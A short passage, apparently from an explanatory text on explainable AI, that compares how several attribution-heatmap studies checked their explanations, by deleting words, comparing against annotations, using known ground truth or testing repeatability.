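The stronger studies also had evidence that didn't depend on how convincing the heatmap looked. Arras and colleagues deleted words, and Eberle and colleagues compared the digit counts with annotated pages. In the climate benchmark, the correct contributions were already known. Horst and colleagues showed that their results were repeatable, which is useful but weaker evidence, because a model can rely on the same misleading feature every time.
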